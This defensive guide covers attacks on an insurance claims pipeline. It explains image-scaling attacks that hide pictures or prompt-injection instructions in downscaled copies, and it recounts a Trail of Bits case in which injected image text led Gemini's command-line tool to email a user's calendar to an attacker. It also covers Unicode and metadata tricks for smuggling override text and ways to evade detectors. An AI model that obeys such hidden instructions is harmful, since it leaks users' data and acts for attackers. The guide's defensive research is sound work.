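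The second is keeping decoders patched, including those bundled with other software. The flawed decoder was in a copy of FFmpeg that came with OpenCV, so updating the server's own copy of FFmpeg would not have replaced it. Miggo's *CVE 2026 22778*, an entry in a security company's database, records that vLLM's developers fixed this half of the problem by moving to a newer OpenCV package. An operator needs an inventory that lists bundled libraries as well as directly installed packages.

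The third is to run the decoder in an isolated process that receives the bytes of one file and returns a width, a height and the raw pixels. The process has no network connection, no passwords and no access to the customer database, and the operating system ends it if it uses more than, say, 500 MB of memory or five seconds. An attacker who takes it over controls very little, unless they also know of a flaw in the operating system. They could still alter the next customer's photograph if the same process decoded it, so each file should get a fresh process. If starting one takes 50 milliseconds of processor time, a million requests a day take about 14 hours, which is less than one processor core provides in a day. The main program should confirm that the number of pixel bytes it gets back equals width × height × 3. It should also refuse Python's "pickle" format for saved objects, since opening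 a pickle can run code.

The last is a generic error message. The customer needs to know only that the service could not read the photograph and that it accepts JPEG and PNG files. The technical details belong in a private log, with a reference number that the customer can quote. vLLM's developers instead kept the detailed messages and stripped memory addresses from them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), they applied the stripping function at four places in the code, but other parts of the server still returned raw error text. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 3408* rates the remaining leak 5.3 (medium severity) because an attacker would need a second flaw to exploit it. A fixed message avoids the need to recognise every kind of secret that an error might contain, though it too must cover every route.

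### Pictures that change when they shrink

Resizing can turn a correctly decoded photograph into a different picture before it reaches the model. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 500 by 500. Each pixel of the small picture represents an 8 by 8 block of the large one. Nearest-neighbour reduction, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63, so the small picture depends on only 250,000 of the original 16 million pixels, or 1.6%. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture, and a person looking at the large one may not notice the change.

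More refined methods use more of the original pixels, but often still a small share. Bilinear downscaling calculates each new pixel from four old ones, and bicubic downscaling uses 16. Unless the software adjusts for the scaling factor, these numbers stay the same however much the image shrinks.

| Method | Pixels read for each new pixel | Share read, 4,000 to 500 | Share read, 4,000 to 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
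| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Bilinear, unadjusted | 4 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Bicubic, unadjusted | 16 | 25% | 5.0% |
| Averaging over the block | All | 100% | 100% |

The attacker's task is a well-defined optimisation problem. Let S be the harmless large picture, T the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ the change to S. The attacker looks for

the smallest ‖Δ‖² such that |shrink(S + Δ) − T| ≤ τ at every pixel,

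where τ is a small tolerance and every colour value stays between 0 and 255. The classifier appears nowhere in this problem. The attacker needs to know only the reduction method and the final size. A classifier that resisted every adversarial example would still be fooled, because it would correctly grade a picture of a wrecked car.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured the effect with 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. He resized each to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, hid a 299-by-299 photograph inside it, and shrank the result with TensorFlow's default settings. A classifier called Inception then identified the hidden picture correctly 86.6% of the time, close to its 86.9% accuracy on clean photographs. It identified the picture visible to a person only 0.2% of the time. The hidden pictures did not appear at the 224-by-224 input size of a second classifier, VGG16,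 but stray pixels from them reduced its accuracy on the visible pictures from 71.3% to 34.3%.

Lohn also hid two pictures in one file, so that a sloth at full size became a shark when resized to 299 pixels and a boat at 224. The claims service's two models take pictures of different sizes, so checking the classifier's copy would not show what the language model received.

### Averaging, size limits and previews

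Averaging removes the cause of the problem. Suppose that all 64 pixels in a block have a brightness of 200 and the attacker wants the corresponding pixel in the reduced image to be 40. With nearest-neighbour reduction, changing one pixel from 200 to 40 is enough. With averaging, that change lowers the result only to 197.5. To reach 40, the attacker has to darken at least 52 of the 64 pixels, which anyone looking at the full-size image would see.

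Lohn tested antialiasing, a method similar to averaging that computes each new pixel from a wide area of the old picture. It cut Inception's success on the hidden pictures from 86.6% to 0.3%, about chance level, and its accuracy on clean photographs from 86.9% to 85.0%. Lohn warns that antialiasing can be far slower on large images. At the time, TensorFlow and OpenCV did not use it by default. An operator should test the installed version by shrinking a pattern of single-pixel dots and checking whether they blur, which indicates antialiasing, or vanish.

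*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) went further, claiming a defence that stops every variant of the attack. The defence either averages all the pixels when shrinking a picture or uses neighbouring pixels to repair those that will be sampled. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) objected that altered pixels still contribute to an average, leaving faint traces of the hidden picture, and that repairing pixels can lower the quality of unaltered pictures. The first objection seems minor for a classifier, given Lohn's results.

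A newer kind of picture is a more serious problem for the claim, at least if "every variant" includes pictures that do not rely on ignored pixels. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, hid written instructions in textures such as foliage and woven cloth. The words were hard for a model to read at 512 by 512 pixels but became readable when the picture shrank to 64 by 64. Averaging does not destroy such lettering. The attack worked on 68% of 100 pictures without a defence and on 67% with averaging. The success rate was also 67% with a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and with a blur, and it was 69% with JPEG compression followed by averaging.

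These pictures probably pose little threat to the claims service, because the effect depended on shrinking images drastically. In the main experiment, which used different pictures and four commercial models, the success rate fell from 59% at 64 pixels to 7% at 224. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) gives 512 to 1,024 pixels on the longer side as common sizes in deployment. The operator should still choose averaging because it stops the easier attack, but should not treat it as a complete defence.

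If the language model accepts pictures up to 1,024 pixels wide, the service can avoid shrinking them by refusing anything larger. This would not work for the classifier, because a 224-pixel limit would leave the claims handler unable to judge the damage. Even with a 1,024-pixel limit, the handler would lose some detail, and the company's app would have to shrink nearly every photograph before sending it.

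The service can also show the reduced picture to a person. An assistant that works on the user's behalf should show it to the user, who may be passing on a stranger's picture in good faith. In the claims service, the customer may be the attacker, so the claims handler should see the preview next to the full photograph. The preview is very easy to add, but it works only if a busy person looks at both pictures.

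### Detecting the attack

Preventing an image-scaling attack doesn't tell the company that someone attempted one. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested ways to detect the altered pictures. They made 585 attack pictures for each of seven combinations of library and downscaling method, and added 585 clean photographs. They used half of each set to choose a threshold that would flag 1% of clean pictures, and tested on the other half.

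One family of detectors looks for peaks in a picture's frequency spectrum (a description of the picture as a sum of waves). The attacker changes pixels on an evenly spaced grid, which produces peaks at predictable places in the spectrum. The other family shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and measures how far the result differs from the original. This blurs an ordinary photograph but turns an attack picture into a different image. A variant reconstructs the suspect pixels from their neighbours and compares the picture before and after.

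When the attacker replaced the whole picture, the best frequency detector was right every time in the test, and the repair-and-compare detector was right 99.8% of the time. Both figures are accuracies, the share of correct decisions on a test set in which half the pictures were attacks. Accuracy and detection rate differ more in the harder test, where the attacker added only a small mark to the reduced picture. The best detector's accuracy there was 89.8%, which the paper's introduction describes as a detection rate of 90%. But the detector also flagged 1.07% of clean pictures, so it caught about 81% of the attacks. By the same arithmetic, the best comparison method had an accuracy of 76.4% and caught about 54%. Most of the others scored close to 50% because they flagged almost nothing.

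Zero false alarms on about 292 clean photographs also does not firmly rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. A detector with that rate would have roughly a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them, and at the claims service it would wrongly flag 10,000 honest customers a day.

The ranking reversed when the attacker knew about the detector. By adding extra peaks to the spectrum, Quiring and colleagues cut the accuracy of the best frequency detector from 100% to 62%, while 99% of the attacks still worked. They argue that an attacker cannot use this method to evade a detector that compares a picture with its shrunk and re-enlarged copy, because whatever appears in the small picture must also appear in the enlarged one. The argument is good, but they supported it by inspecting the libraries' code and did not test it with an attack. They recommend using both families of detector together, alongside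 prevention.

Their study also retested an earlier detector. In 2020, Kim and colleagues had reported 99.9% accuracy for a set of three methods, one of which counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum. The peak-counting method scored 50% in the 2023 test, no better than guessing. Ordinary photographs can contain peaks too. One of the study's examples shows a radiator grille, which would be common in photographs sent to a motor insurer.

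Comparing versions also worked best against the hidden lettering. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads a picture at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if the same words appear consistently in the smaller versions but not in the large one. On 70 attack pictures it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and it rejected none of 70 clean pictures. After one round of adapting the attack to the detector, the success rate on 40 new pictures was 43% without the detector and 15% with it. One round is a weak test. Ten readings per photograph would also mean ten million model calls a day at the claims service.

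Research on these attacks mostly concerned classifiers until 2025, when the security company Trail of Bits used them against commercial language-model products. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* reports successful prompt injections through Google Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, as well as Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. In the most serious case, a user gave the command-line tool a picture that looked harmless, but the reduced copy contained instructions. The tool then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The connected service was set by default to approve every action without asking.

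The researchers first had to find out how each product shrank images, and they did so by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Keeping the method secret is therefore a weak defence. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model worked from the reduced one.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them and, if shrinking is unavoidable, showing users exactly what the model receives. It advises against searching for the least vulnerable reduction method. Lohn's results give reason to doubt this advice, since they show that the choice of method matters a great deal against the ordinary attack, though Zhao and colleagues' pictures lend it some support. The company's strongest recommendation is that text in a picture should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.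 In the claims service, this means that the language model cannot approve a payment.

### Text in canonical form

Text that looks the same to a person can also be stored as different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines several normalisation forms. The mildest common form, NFC, only merges different encodings of the same character, such as the two ways of storing "é". The stronger NFKC also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of others. It turns the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting into ordinary ones, so an attacker cannot get "ignore" past a stored pattern by writing it as "ｉｇｎｏｒｅ".

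NFKC also damages legitimate text. It turns "2 m²" into "2 m2", and "a 3½-inch dent" into "a 31⁄2-inch dent", which a language model could easily read as thirty-one halves. It can also make text longer. One Arabic character that represents a whole religious phrase becomes 18 characters, so a description of 4,000 characters could grow to 72,000. The program should therefore check the length again after normalising.

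Neither form removes invisible characters. A zero-width space in the middle of a word stops a pattern from matching it. Unicode also has invisible "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation. An attacker can use them to write a whole sentence that some language models can read but the claims handler can't see.

Many languages need some invisible characters, so deleting all of them would damage legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner inside common words, including many verbs, and without it the letters join incorrectly and the word is misspelled. Several South Asian scripts use a related character, the zero-width joiner, to choose the correct letter shape. The joiner also holds many emoji together, so deleting it splits a family emoji into separate people. Tag characters also have a legitimate use in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and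 Wales. A sensible rule for the claims service is to delete tag characters outside those flags, delete zero-width spaces, and keep joiners and non-joiners only between letters or emoji that use them.

Look-alike letters are harder to handle. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical but have different code points, and no normalisation form merges them because they are different letters. Unicode publishes a table of such pairs for comparing strings, but using it to rewrite the text would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". Flagging words that mix two alphabets is safer because honest writers seldom mix them, although brand names and typing mistakes will cause some false alarms.

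The policy number doesn't need this treatment, because the schema allows only capital letters and digits, which the program can restrict to the basic Latin set. The service can keep two copies of the free text. The language model receives a lightly cleaned copy in NFC. The service reduces the second copy with NFKC and the table of look-alikes, then compares it with known attacks. No person or model reads this second copy.

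The second copy creates a new way to break the governing rule. If the program deletes invisible characters from the comparison copy but leaves them in the model's copy, a sentence hidden in those characters reaches the model unchecked. The program must therefore delete from the model's copy anything it deletes from the comparison copy, or check it separately. It must also finish all decoding before the checks run, because a later program that converts web codes such as "&amp;#105;" into letters would create text that the checks never examined.

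A more drastic conversion is to render all untrusted text as an image before giving it to the model. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Render Before Reading*. They had found that models which accept both text and images are more likely to follow a hostile instruction when it arrives as text. Across ten models and two sets of tests, rendering consistently reduced successful prompt injection, even against attackers who knew about the defence, and largely preserved the models' usefulness. It would also remove invisible characters, since they don't appear in the image. The benefit may not last, because it appears to come from models having learned to follow instructions mainly in text. When the researchers trained models on harmless instructions in images, the gap between the two formats shrank.

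### Re-encoding and smoothing

Saving the decoded pixels as a new file removes metadata, appended archives, hidden colours and anything else that is not part of the visible picture. Re-encoding or smoothing an image also removes some adversarial alterations, but not all.

JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a set of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. Suppose the step size is 16 and a pattern's strength is 35, which rounds to 32. If an attacker raises the strength to 38, it still rounds to 32 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 41, it rounds to 48, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 16. An attacker who knows the step size can choose changes that rounding will enlarge.

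Smoothing has a similar weakness. If a program replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, random changes of plus or minus 8 mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 2.7. But if an attacker raises all nine pixels by 8, the average also rises by 8. Smoothing also turns a scratch one pixel wide and 90 units darker than the paint into a smear three pixels wide and 30 units darker. For a service that looks for scratches, that loss of contrast outweighs the protection. Lohn describes antialiasing and added noise as partly effective against some adversarial examples, and operators should not expect much more.

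The loss in accuracy depends heavily on whether the model was trained on images converted the same way. *SysNoise* measures the effect of accidental differences in conversion, not attacks. A ResNet-50 scored 76.6% when trained and tested with Pillow's bilinear reduction, which averages over the whole area, and 76.1% when trained and tested with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. The safer method therefore did not reduce accuracy when training matched use. Training with the first method and testing with the second lowered accuracy to 72.1%. Training on a random mixture of reduction methods kept it between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six methods tested. Adversarial training did not help in the same way, and it often made the drop in accuracy larger when the decoder or reduction method changed.

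The claims service should therefore use one decoder, shrink photographs by averaging pixels, and retrain the classifier on photographs processed this way. Extra smoothing is harder to justify. If it lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, the classifier would misgrade 20,000 more photographs a day, while the service receives 100 attacks a day, only some of which alter pixels.

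## Examining metadata for signs of tampering

The pipeline examines the original upload because re-encoding removes a photograph's metadata (information about the picture that is stored alongside it in the file). Metadata can show that a photograph's history differs from what the customer said, but it is much less useful for detecting whether somebody made the photograph to mislead a model.

### What a file contains besides the picture

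Most phones write Exif (Exchangeable Image File Format) fields into every photograph. These usually record the time of capture, the camera's make and model, the exposure, the image's dimensions and display orientation and, if the owner allows it, the phone's coordinates. An editing program may add its own name and the date of the last change, and some programs write a longer editing history in a separate block. IPTC fields hold the captions and credits that news organisations use. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) class both Exif and IPTC as non-secure metadata because no digital signature protects them and anyone can easily edit them.

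The Exif block often includes a separate thumbnail, typically 160 by 120 pixels, that a phone can display without decoding the full picture. Some editing programs change the main picture but leave the old thumbnail in place.

Every JPEG file also contains compression tables, which list the step sizes that the encoder used for rounding. The decoder needs these tables, so nobody can simply delete them. A common open-source encoder calculates each step from a base value b and a quality setting Q. For settings from 50 to 100,

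step = ⌊(b × (200 − 2Q) + 50) / 100⌋, with a minimum of 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first base value for brightness is 16, so a quality of 90 gives a step of 3 and a quality of 75 gives a step of 8. Some phone makers use tables of their own. The tables can therefore show whether the phone named in the Exif fields could have been the last program to save the file.

Documents also have metadata, such as the author, the program that made the file, and the dates it was created and modified. The claims service accepts only photographs, but an insurer that also takes repair invoices as PDFs could compare these dates with the date on the invoice. If an invoice dated 2 March has a creation date of 20 March, the garage may have backdated it, or may just have issued a new copy to a customer who lost the first one.

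### Four mismatches in one photograph

Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a dented door and says the accident happened on 12 March. The service compares the photograph's metadata with the claim form and the decoded picture, and finds four mismatches.

| Check | Finding | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Capture time against claim time | Exif gives 9 March, three days before the accident | The customer entered the wrong date, or a camera's clock reset when its battery ran out |
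| Thumbnail against picture | The thumbnail shows the same door without a dent | A program copied one photograph's metadata, including the thumbnail, to a whole batch |
| Stated camera against compression settings | The phone's maker uses its own tables, but the file has the common encoder's tables at quality 90 | The customer cropped the picture in an app, or a messaging service compressed it again |
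| Declared against actual dimensions | Exif gives 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, but the picture is 3,600 by 2,700 | The customer cropped the picture and the app left the old values in place |

A mismatch between the thumbnail and the picture is the hardest of these signs to explain innocently, but comparing the two is a coarse check. Shrinking a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 160 reduces everything by a factor of 25. The comparison can expose an added dent 500 pixels across, which still covers 20 pixels of the thumbnail, but it will miss an added scratch 10 pixels wide, which covers less than half a pixel. The program also has to allow for cropping, rotation and changes in brightness, which make a picture differ from an old thumbnail even when nobody has tampered with it.

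A capture date three days earlier than expected is a reason to ask about the image. A difference of a few hours is very weak evidence of tampering, because the main Exif date field doesn't include a time zone and the field that does is optional.

The last two mismatches, in the compression tables and the dimensions, probably have a single cause, because one crop would change both. A scoring rule that adds a point for each mismatch would then count the same crop twice. The compression check also needs reference tables for each phone model, which somebody has to update when a manufacturer changes its camera software.

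The insurer's own app can cause these mismatches, because it shrinks very large photographs and converts iPhone pictures to JPEG, which changes the tables and often the dimensions. The app should copy the original Exif fields into the upload and mark the file as converted. Otherwise, the service will flag customers who used the app as intended. Someone who controls the phone could forge that mark, so it can account for a mismatch but doesn't prove that the photograph is genuine.

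A sensible next step is for the claims handler to ask for another photograph of the door from a different angle. None of the four findings justifies refusing the claim automatically, given the harm done by wrongly flagging claims.

### Changed metadata, changed pixels, adversarial input

Tampering checks can lead to three separate conclusions, which people often treat as one: that somebody changed the metadata, that somebody changed the pixels, and that the input is adversarial, or designed to make a model fail. Four photographs show how one of these can be true when another is false.

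| Photograph | Metadata changed? | Pixels changed? | Designed to mislead a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer deletes the location for privacy | Yes | No | No |
| A customer brightens a picture taken at night | Usually | Yes | No |
| An attacker alters pixels and restores the original metadata | No visible change | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker tapes a printed instruction to the door and photographs it | No | No | Yes |

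The attack in the third row takes little work. The attacker decodes a genuine photograph and changes each colour value by up to 8, the perturbation limit used earlier. They save the result with the original compression tables, copy the original Exif fields into the new file, and generate a new thumbnail from the altered picture. The rounding in JPEG compression may weaken the attack, but the attacker can test the saved file and adjust the pixels until it works. The file will pass all four checks because its date, camera, tables and dimensions agree, and the alteration is too faint to notice in a thumbnail of 160 by 120 pixels.

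The later layers should therefore run even when the metadata is consistent. Metadata checks are better at catching forged evidence, where the attacker wants to deceive the insurer about the car. Even then, they mostly catch people who did not know about the checks or did not bother to evade them, since anyone with a free metadata editor can change a date.

### Missing metadata

Many genuine photographs arrive with no metadata. The customer may have received the picture from a witness through a messaging service that removes metadata, or may have sent a screenshot. Signed records disappear in the same way. Software writer Goedecke notes that a signed photograph loses its provenance manifest when someone sends it as a Facebook message and then downloads it.

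If 60% of legitimate photographs and 80% of attacks arrived without Exif fields, the claims service would receive about 600,000 photographs without them each day, and 80 of those would be attacks. A photograph without these fields would have a 0.013% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.010% for photographs overall. Sending every photograph without Exif fields for further checking would overwhelm the claims handlers and still miss 20 attacks a day.

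Some services have begun to preserve or display provenance records. Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the Android app can now show how compatible photographs, videos and sound recordings were made. It shows nothing for files without a record, and it does not label any file real or fake. As more services preserve these records, a missing record will gradually become more informative, but the insurer can measure how informative it is in its own traffic before relying on it.

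### How a signed provenance manifest works

A provenance manifest is harder to forge than an Exif field because it has a digital signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the stated aim is to make people aware of altered content by giving them its source and its changes. For a photograph, the process works like this:

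1. The camera computes a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one of the hashed bytes in the file changes. It leaves out a stated set of bytes, called the exclusion range. Some exclusion is unavoidable, because the manifest will sit inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself.
2. The camera's software writes assertions. C2PA's implementation guidance defines an assertion as labelled data representing a statement that somebody makes about the file, for example when and how they created it.
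3. The software combines the assertions with the hash and signs the result with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. It attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to the signer. A separate timestamp authority may also certify the time of signing.
4. The software stores the signed manifest in the photograph.
5. Whoever receives the photograph runs a validator. The program finds the manifest, checks the digital signature, and confirms that the signer's certificate belongs to a trust list. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.
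6. The recipient decides how far to trust the signer's statements.

The validator can't do step 6. Young and colleagues point out that a valid manifest does not prove the content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. If a phone correctly signs a photograph of a neighbour's dented car, the manifest will be valid even though the claim is false.

Re-encoding an image changes its bytes, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches even when the picture looks the same. The service must therefore validate the manifest on the original upload before re-encoding it, and its app should send signed photographs unconverted whenever they fit the size limit.

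### What a valid manifest guarantees

Young and colleagues examined manifests together with invisible watermarks and fingerprints. An invisible watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels that a detector can read. A fingerprint is a code computed from the picture's content that stays nearly the same after small edits. They listed 60 combinations of results that the three checks could return for one file, and found that 20 gave high confidence. These counts don't give a failure rate, because some combinations are far more common than others. Until manifests become widespread, for example, most files will have no manifest to validate. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* described the 60 as combinations of methods, which makes the finding sound like a failure rate of two thirds.

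All 20 depend on a valid manifest. Either the file contains one, or a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. The analysis also assumes that a company generated and signed the picture on its own secure servers, but an insurer mostly receives photographs from phones. Young and colleagues say that conventional offline devices cannot give high confidence, because an owner who controls the device may be able to make it sign false statements. They consider the problem more manageable on current phones than on PCs, because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's protections and can certify that the expected signing program is running.

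Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, treats a valid manifest in its report as good evidence that the file has not changed since signing. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They conclude that C2PA achieves neither of the specification's only two security claims, which by their analysis are that a validator can detect tampering with the manifest and that it can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range.

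The researchers' clearest example of the exclusion range is a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone put the location in the excluded bytes, so they could replace it with a false one, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA allows such exclusions so that people can remove private details after signing. An insurer can deal with this particular problem by treating everything in the exclusion range as unsigned.

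Compromised signing keys are more dangerous to an insurer. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the image as valid, another validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Young and colleagues had discussed almost the same attack, in which somebody signs a fake with a stolen certificate. They expected a good validator to catch the fake if the theft was known and the validator's list of trusted signers was reliable, but Adobe's validator accepted the Nikon image even after the problem was known.

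The critique also found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. This matters for an insurance claim that depends on whether the damage came before or after the policy started. Certification offers limited reassurance, since the researchers say that C2PA's programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine source code.

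None of the four cases that Golaszewski and colleagues illustrate involves changing the pixels of a properly signed photograph without detection. The hash is still useful to an insurer that mainly wants to know whether somebody edited a dent into a signed photograph. It doesn't help if the attacker can get a fresh digital signature for a fake, as Horshack did.

C2PA appears not to have answered the critique directly. Under its security guidance, which relies on trust lists and trusted timestamps, a manifest can remain valid after the signer's credentials expire or are revoked. This is reasonable, because otherwise every authentic photograph from a camera would become suspect when the camera's certificate expired. But the approach depends on timestamps, which Golaszewski and colleagues say an attacker can replace, and it has not always worked in practice. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's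 Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers say that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

The claims service should validate each manifest on arrival and store the result with the date, the certificate and the version of the validator, because checking again two years later might give a different answer. The service should also keep its own list of signers with known problems.

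### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A signer can produce a valid but misleading manifest by leaving out information. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with an AI model and added an invisible watermark to each. They then signed the pictures with a manifest that described an ordinary edit in a photo editor and omitted the field disclosing AI generation, which the C2PA specification doesn't require. All 500 pictures had a valid manifest and a watermark that contradicted it. The researchers checked one of them with Content Credentials Verify, a public tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative. The tool described the picture as edited by a person and did not mention AI.

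One proposed rule flags any picture that has both an AI watermark and a valid manifest with no AI disclosure. It classified all 3,500 test pictures correctly, including 1,500 that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

The perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because marked and unmarked pictures were easy to tell apart. The watermark held 256 bits, and the detector reported it when at least 75% of them (192) matched. If each bit from an unmarked picture has a 50% chance of matching, about 128 will match, with a standard deviation of 8. Reaching 192 by luck would mean landing eight standard deviations above that average, which is less likely than one in a trillion. In the marked pictures, at least 90% of the bits matched even after the alterations. The researchers tested only one watermark, which was particularly robust. They also used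 a certificate that they had made themselves, so the public tool warned that it did not recognise the issuer. Their test set contained no photographs from real cameras, which make up most of an insurer's traffic.

The rule is still easy to add and worth having. Some insurers may already be able to check the watermarks. FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) reported that Google was launching a detection service for businesses and had suggested insurance fraud as one use. WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) says the EU's requirement to watermark synthetic content applies in full from December 2026, which should make watermarks more common.

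However, a detected watermark doesn't prove that a claim is fraudulent. A customer photographing a dent might use an AI tool to blur a neighbour's number plate, and the tool might watermark the whole picture. A manifest that records which area changed would help show that the edit didn't affect the dent.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is genuine. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking, and attackers can remove many watermarks. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an invisible watermark exposed a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support. When his office released a genuine photograph a few days later, none of the forensic tools could prove that it was real.

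### Accepting data only from known sources

A service can limit where its data comes from instead of examining whatever a customer sends. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant who uploads a PDF bank statement after adding hidden text that makes the lender's model read a higher balance. They propose using an oracle, a program that fetches data from a named source and proves to the recipient that it came from there. The applicant logs in to the bank's website through the oracle, which passes the statement to the lender without giving the applicant a chance to edit it. The bank does not have to change its servers.

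This approach limits the attacker's choice of input, so it can block adversarial examples that no detector would recognise. Allen and colleagues argue for it but do not measure how many attacks it stops. They also state its main weakness, that a trusted source can contain manipulated content, such as an attacker's post on a social media site.

In the claims service, repair estimates are the easiest data to handle this way. The insurer could take an estimate directly from the garage's system and ignore any figure the customer types. That would stop a customer from altering the estimate, but it wouldn't stop a garage that is part of the fraud. The customer's description has to remain free text, so an attacker could still inject an instruction there.

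A photograph of a new dent can't have been copied from a website, so it must come from a camera. The insurer could require customers to take the picture inside its app, which would stop them from uploading an edited file from the gallery. But this would also exclude people who photographed the damage before installing the app, or whose car has since gone to the garage. The app could request pictures from random angles to make it harder to prepare a fake in advance.

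New camera hardware attempts something similar. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a chip from ETH Zurich that signs the data inside the image sensor. C2PA cameras sign later, in the main processor, so an attacker could in principle replace the picture before it gets there. The ETH method is not foolproof, because the sensor will also sign a picture of a screen. Sony's Camera Verify, due to launch on 2 December 2026, addresses this with depth measurements, and its reports can indicate whether the camera recorded a three-dimensional subject or a flat surface, according to Prim.hu's *Vége az AI-val generált kamu képeknek?*. Neither system can establish whose car is in the photograph, and few insurance customers own such a camera.

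### Instructions hidden in metadata

Metadata can carry an attack as well as evidence of one. Exif includes text fields for a description, artist, copyright notice and user comment, and anyone can fill them in. If a programmer at the insurer gave the language model all the metadata in the hope of better summaries, an attacker could move the false sentence about an engineer confirming a total loss into the description field. Like the hidden text in the bank statement, the sentence would reach the model but not the claims handler, who would see only the photograph.

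The schema limits the customer's description to 4,000 characters, but it does not automatically apply to text in the photograph's metadata. A JPEG's Exif block can hold about 65,000 bytes, enough for an injected instruction 16 times as long as that limit. An attacker can also put a command in a short text field, such as the camera model, or in the name of the uploaded file.

A valid digital signature shows who signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't protect against an injected instruction that the signer wrote.

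The pipeline should never pass free text from metadata to the language model. The extraction program should convert each permitted field into a date, a whole number within a range, or an entry from a list of known camera models, and replace anything else with "unknown". If the summary has to mention a mismatch, the checking program can supply one of a few fixed sentences written by the insurer. The claims handler's screen should display any original text as plain characters, because a web page that treats it as code could run an attacker's script.

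### Handling the original file

The order of work has to preserve the evidence without passing it any further than necessary:

1. After the size checks, copy the uploaded bytes to restricted storage and record their hash and time of arrival. Do not open or repair the file first, since any program that saves it may change the evidence.
2. In an isolated process, validate the provenance manifest and extract the permitted fields. Metadata readers can have memory bugs just as image decoders can.
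3. Compare the fields with the claim form and the decoded picture, and record each finding together with the values that caused it.
4. Give the models a stripped copy that contains only the pixels.

The program must apply a picture's orientation field and colour profile before removing them. Phones often store a picture sideways and add an orientation field, so removing the field without turning the picture would give the classifier a sideways car. The colour profile defines how to interpret the colour values, and discarding it without converting them can change the shade of the car's paint.

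Restricted storage means that the image models, the team that trains them and most claims handlers cannot open the originals. At 3 megabytes each, a million photographs a day take up 3 terabytes, or 270 terabytes over 90 days. A reasonable rule is to keep an original until the insurer has settled the claim and the time for disputing it has passed, then delete it along with the extracted fields. The company should set the actual period by the law that governs its claims records.

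Location data needs a stricter rule. Phone coordinates are often accurate to within a few metres, and many customers photograph the damage at home, so stored claim photographs can reveal where customers live. The coordinates are also poor evidence, since a picture taken in the driveway the morning after an accident will not match the scene. If the insurer needs to check location, the program can calculate the distance to the stated scene, keep only a result such as "within 1 kilometre", and leave the coordinates in the restricted original.

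Provenance manifests can also expose the identity of someone who isn't a customer. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human-rights group WITNESS about a filmmaker whose editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to send footage anonymously to investigative reporters, but its manifest could reveal who she is. A bystander who photographs a collision and gives the picture to one of the drivers may face a similar risk. The claims service should use the signer's identity to validate the manifest, then leave that identity out of the claim summary.

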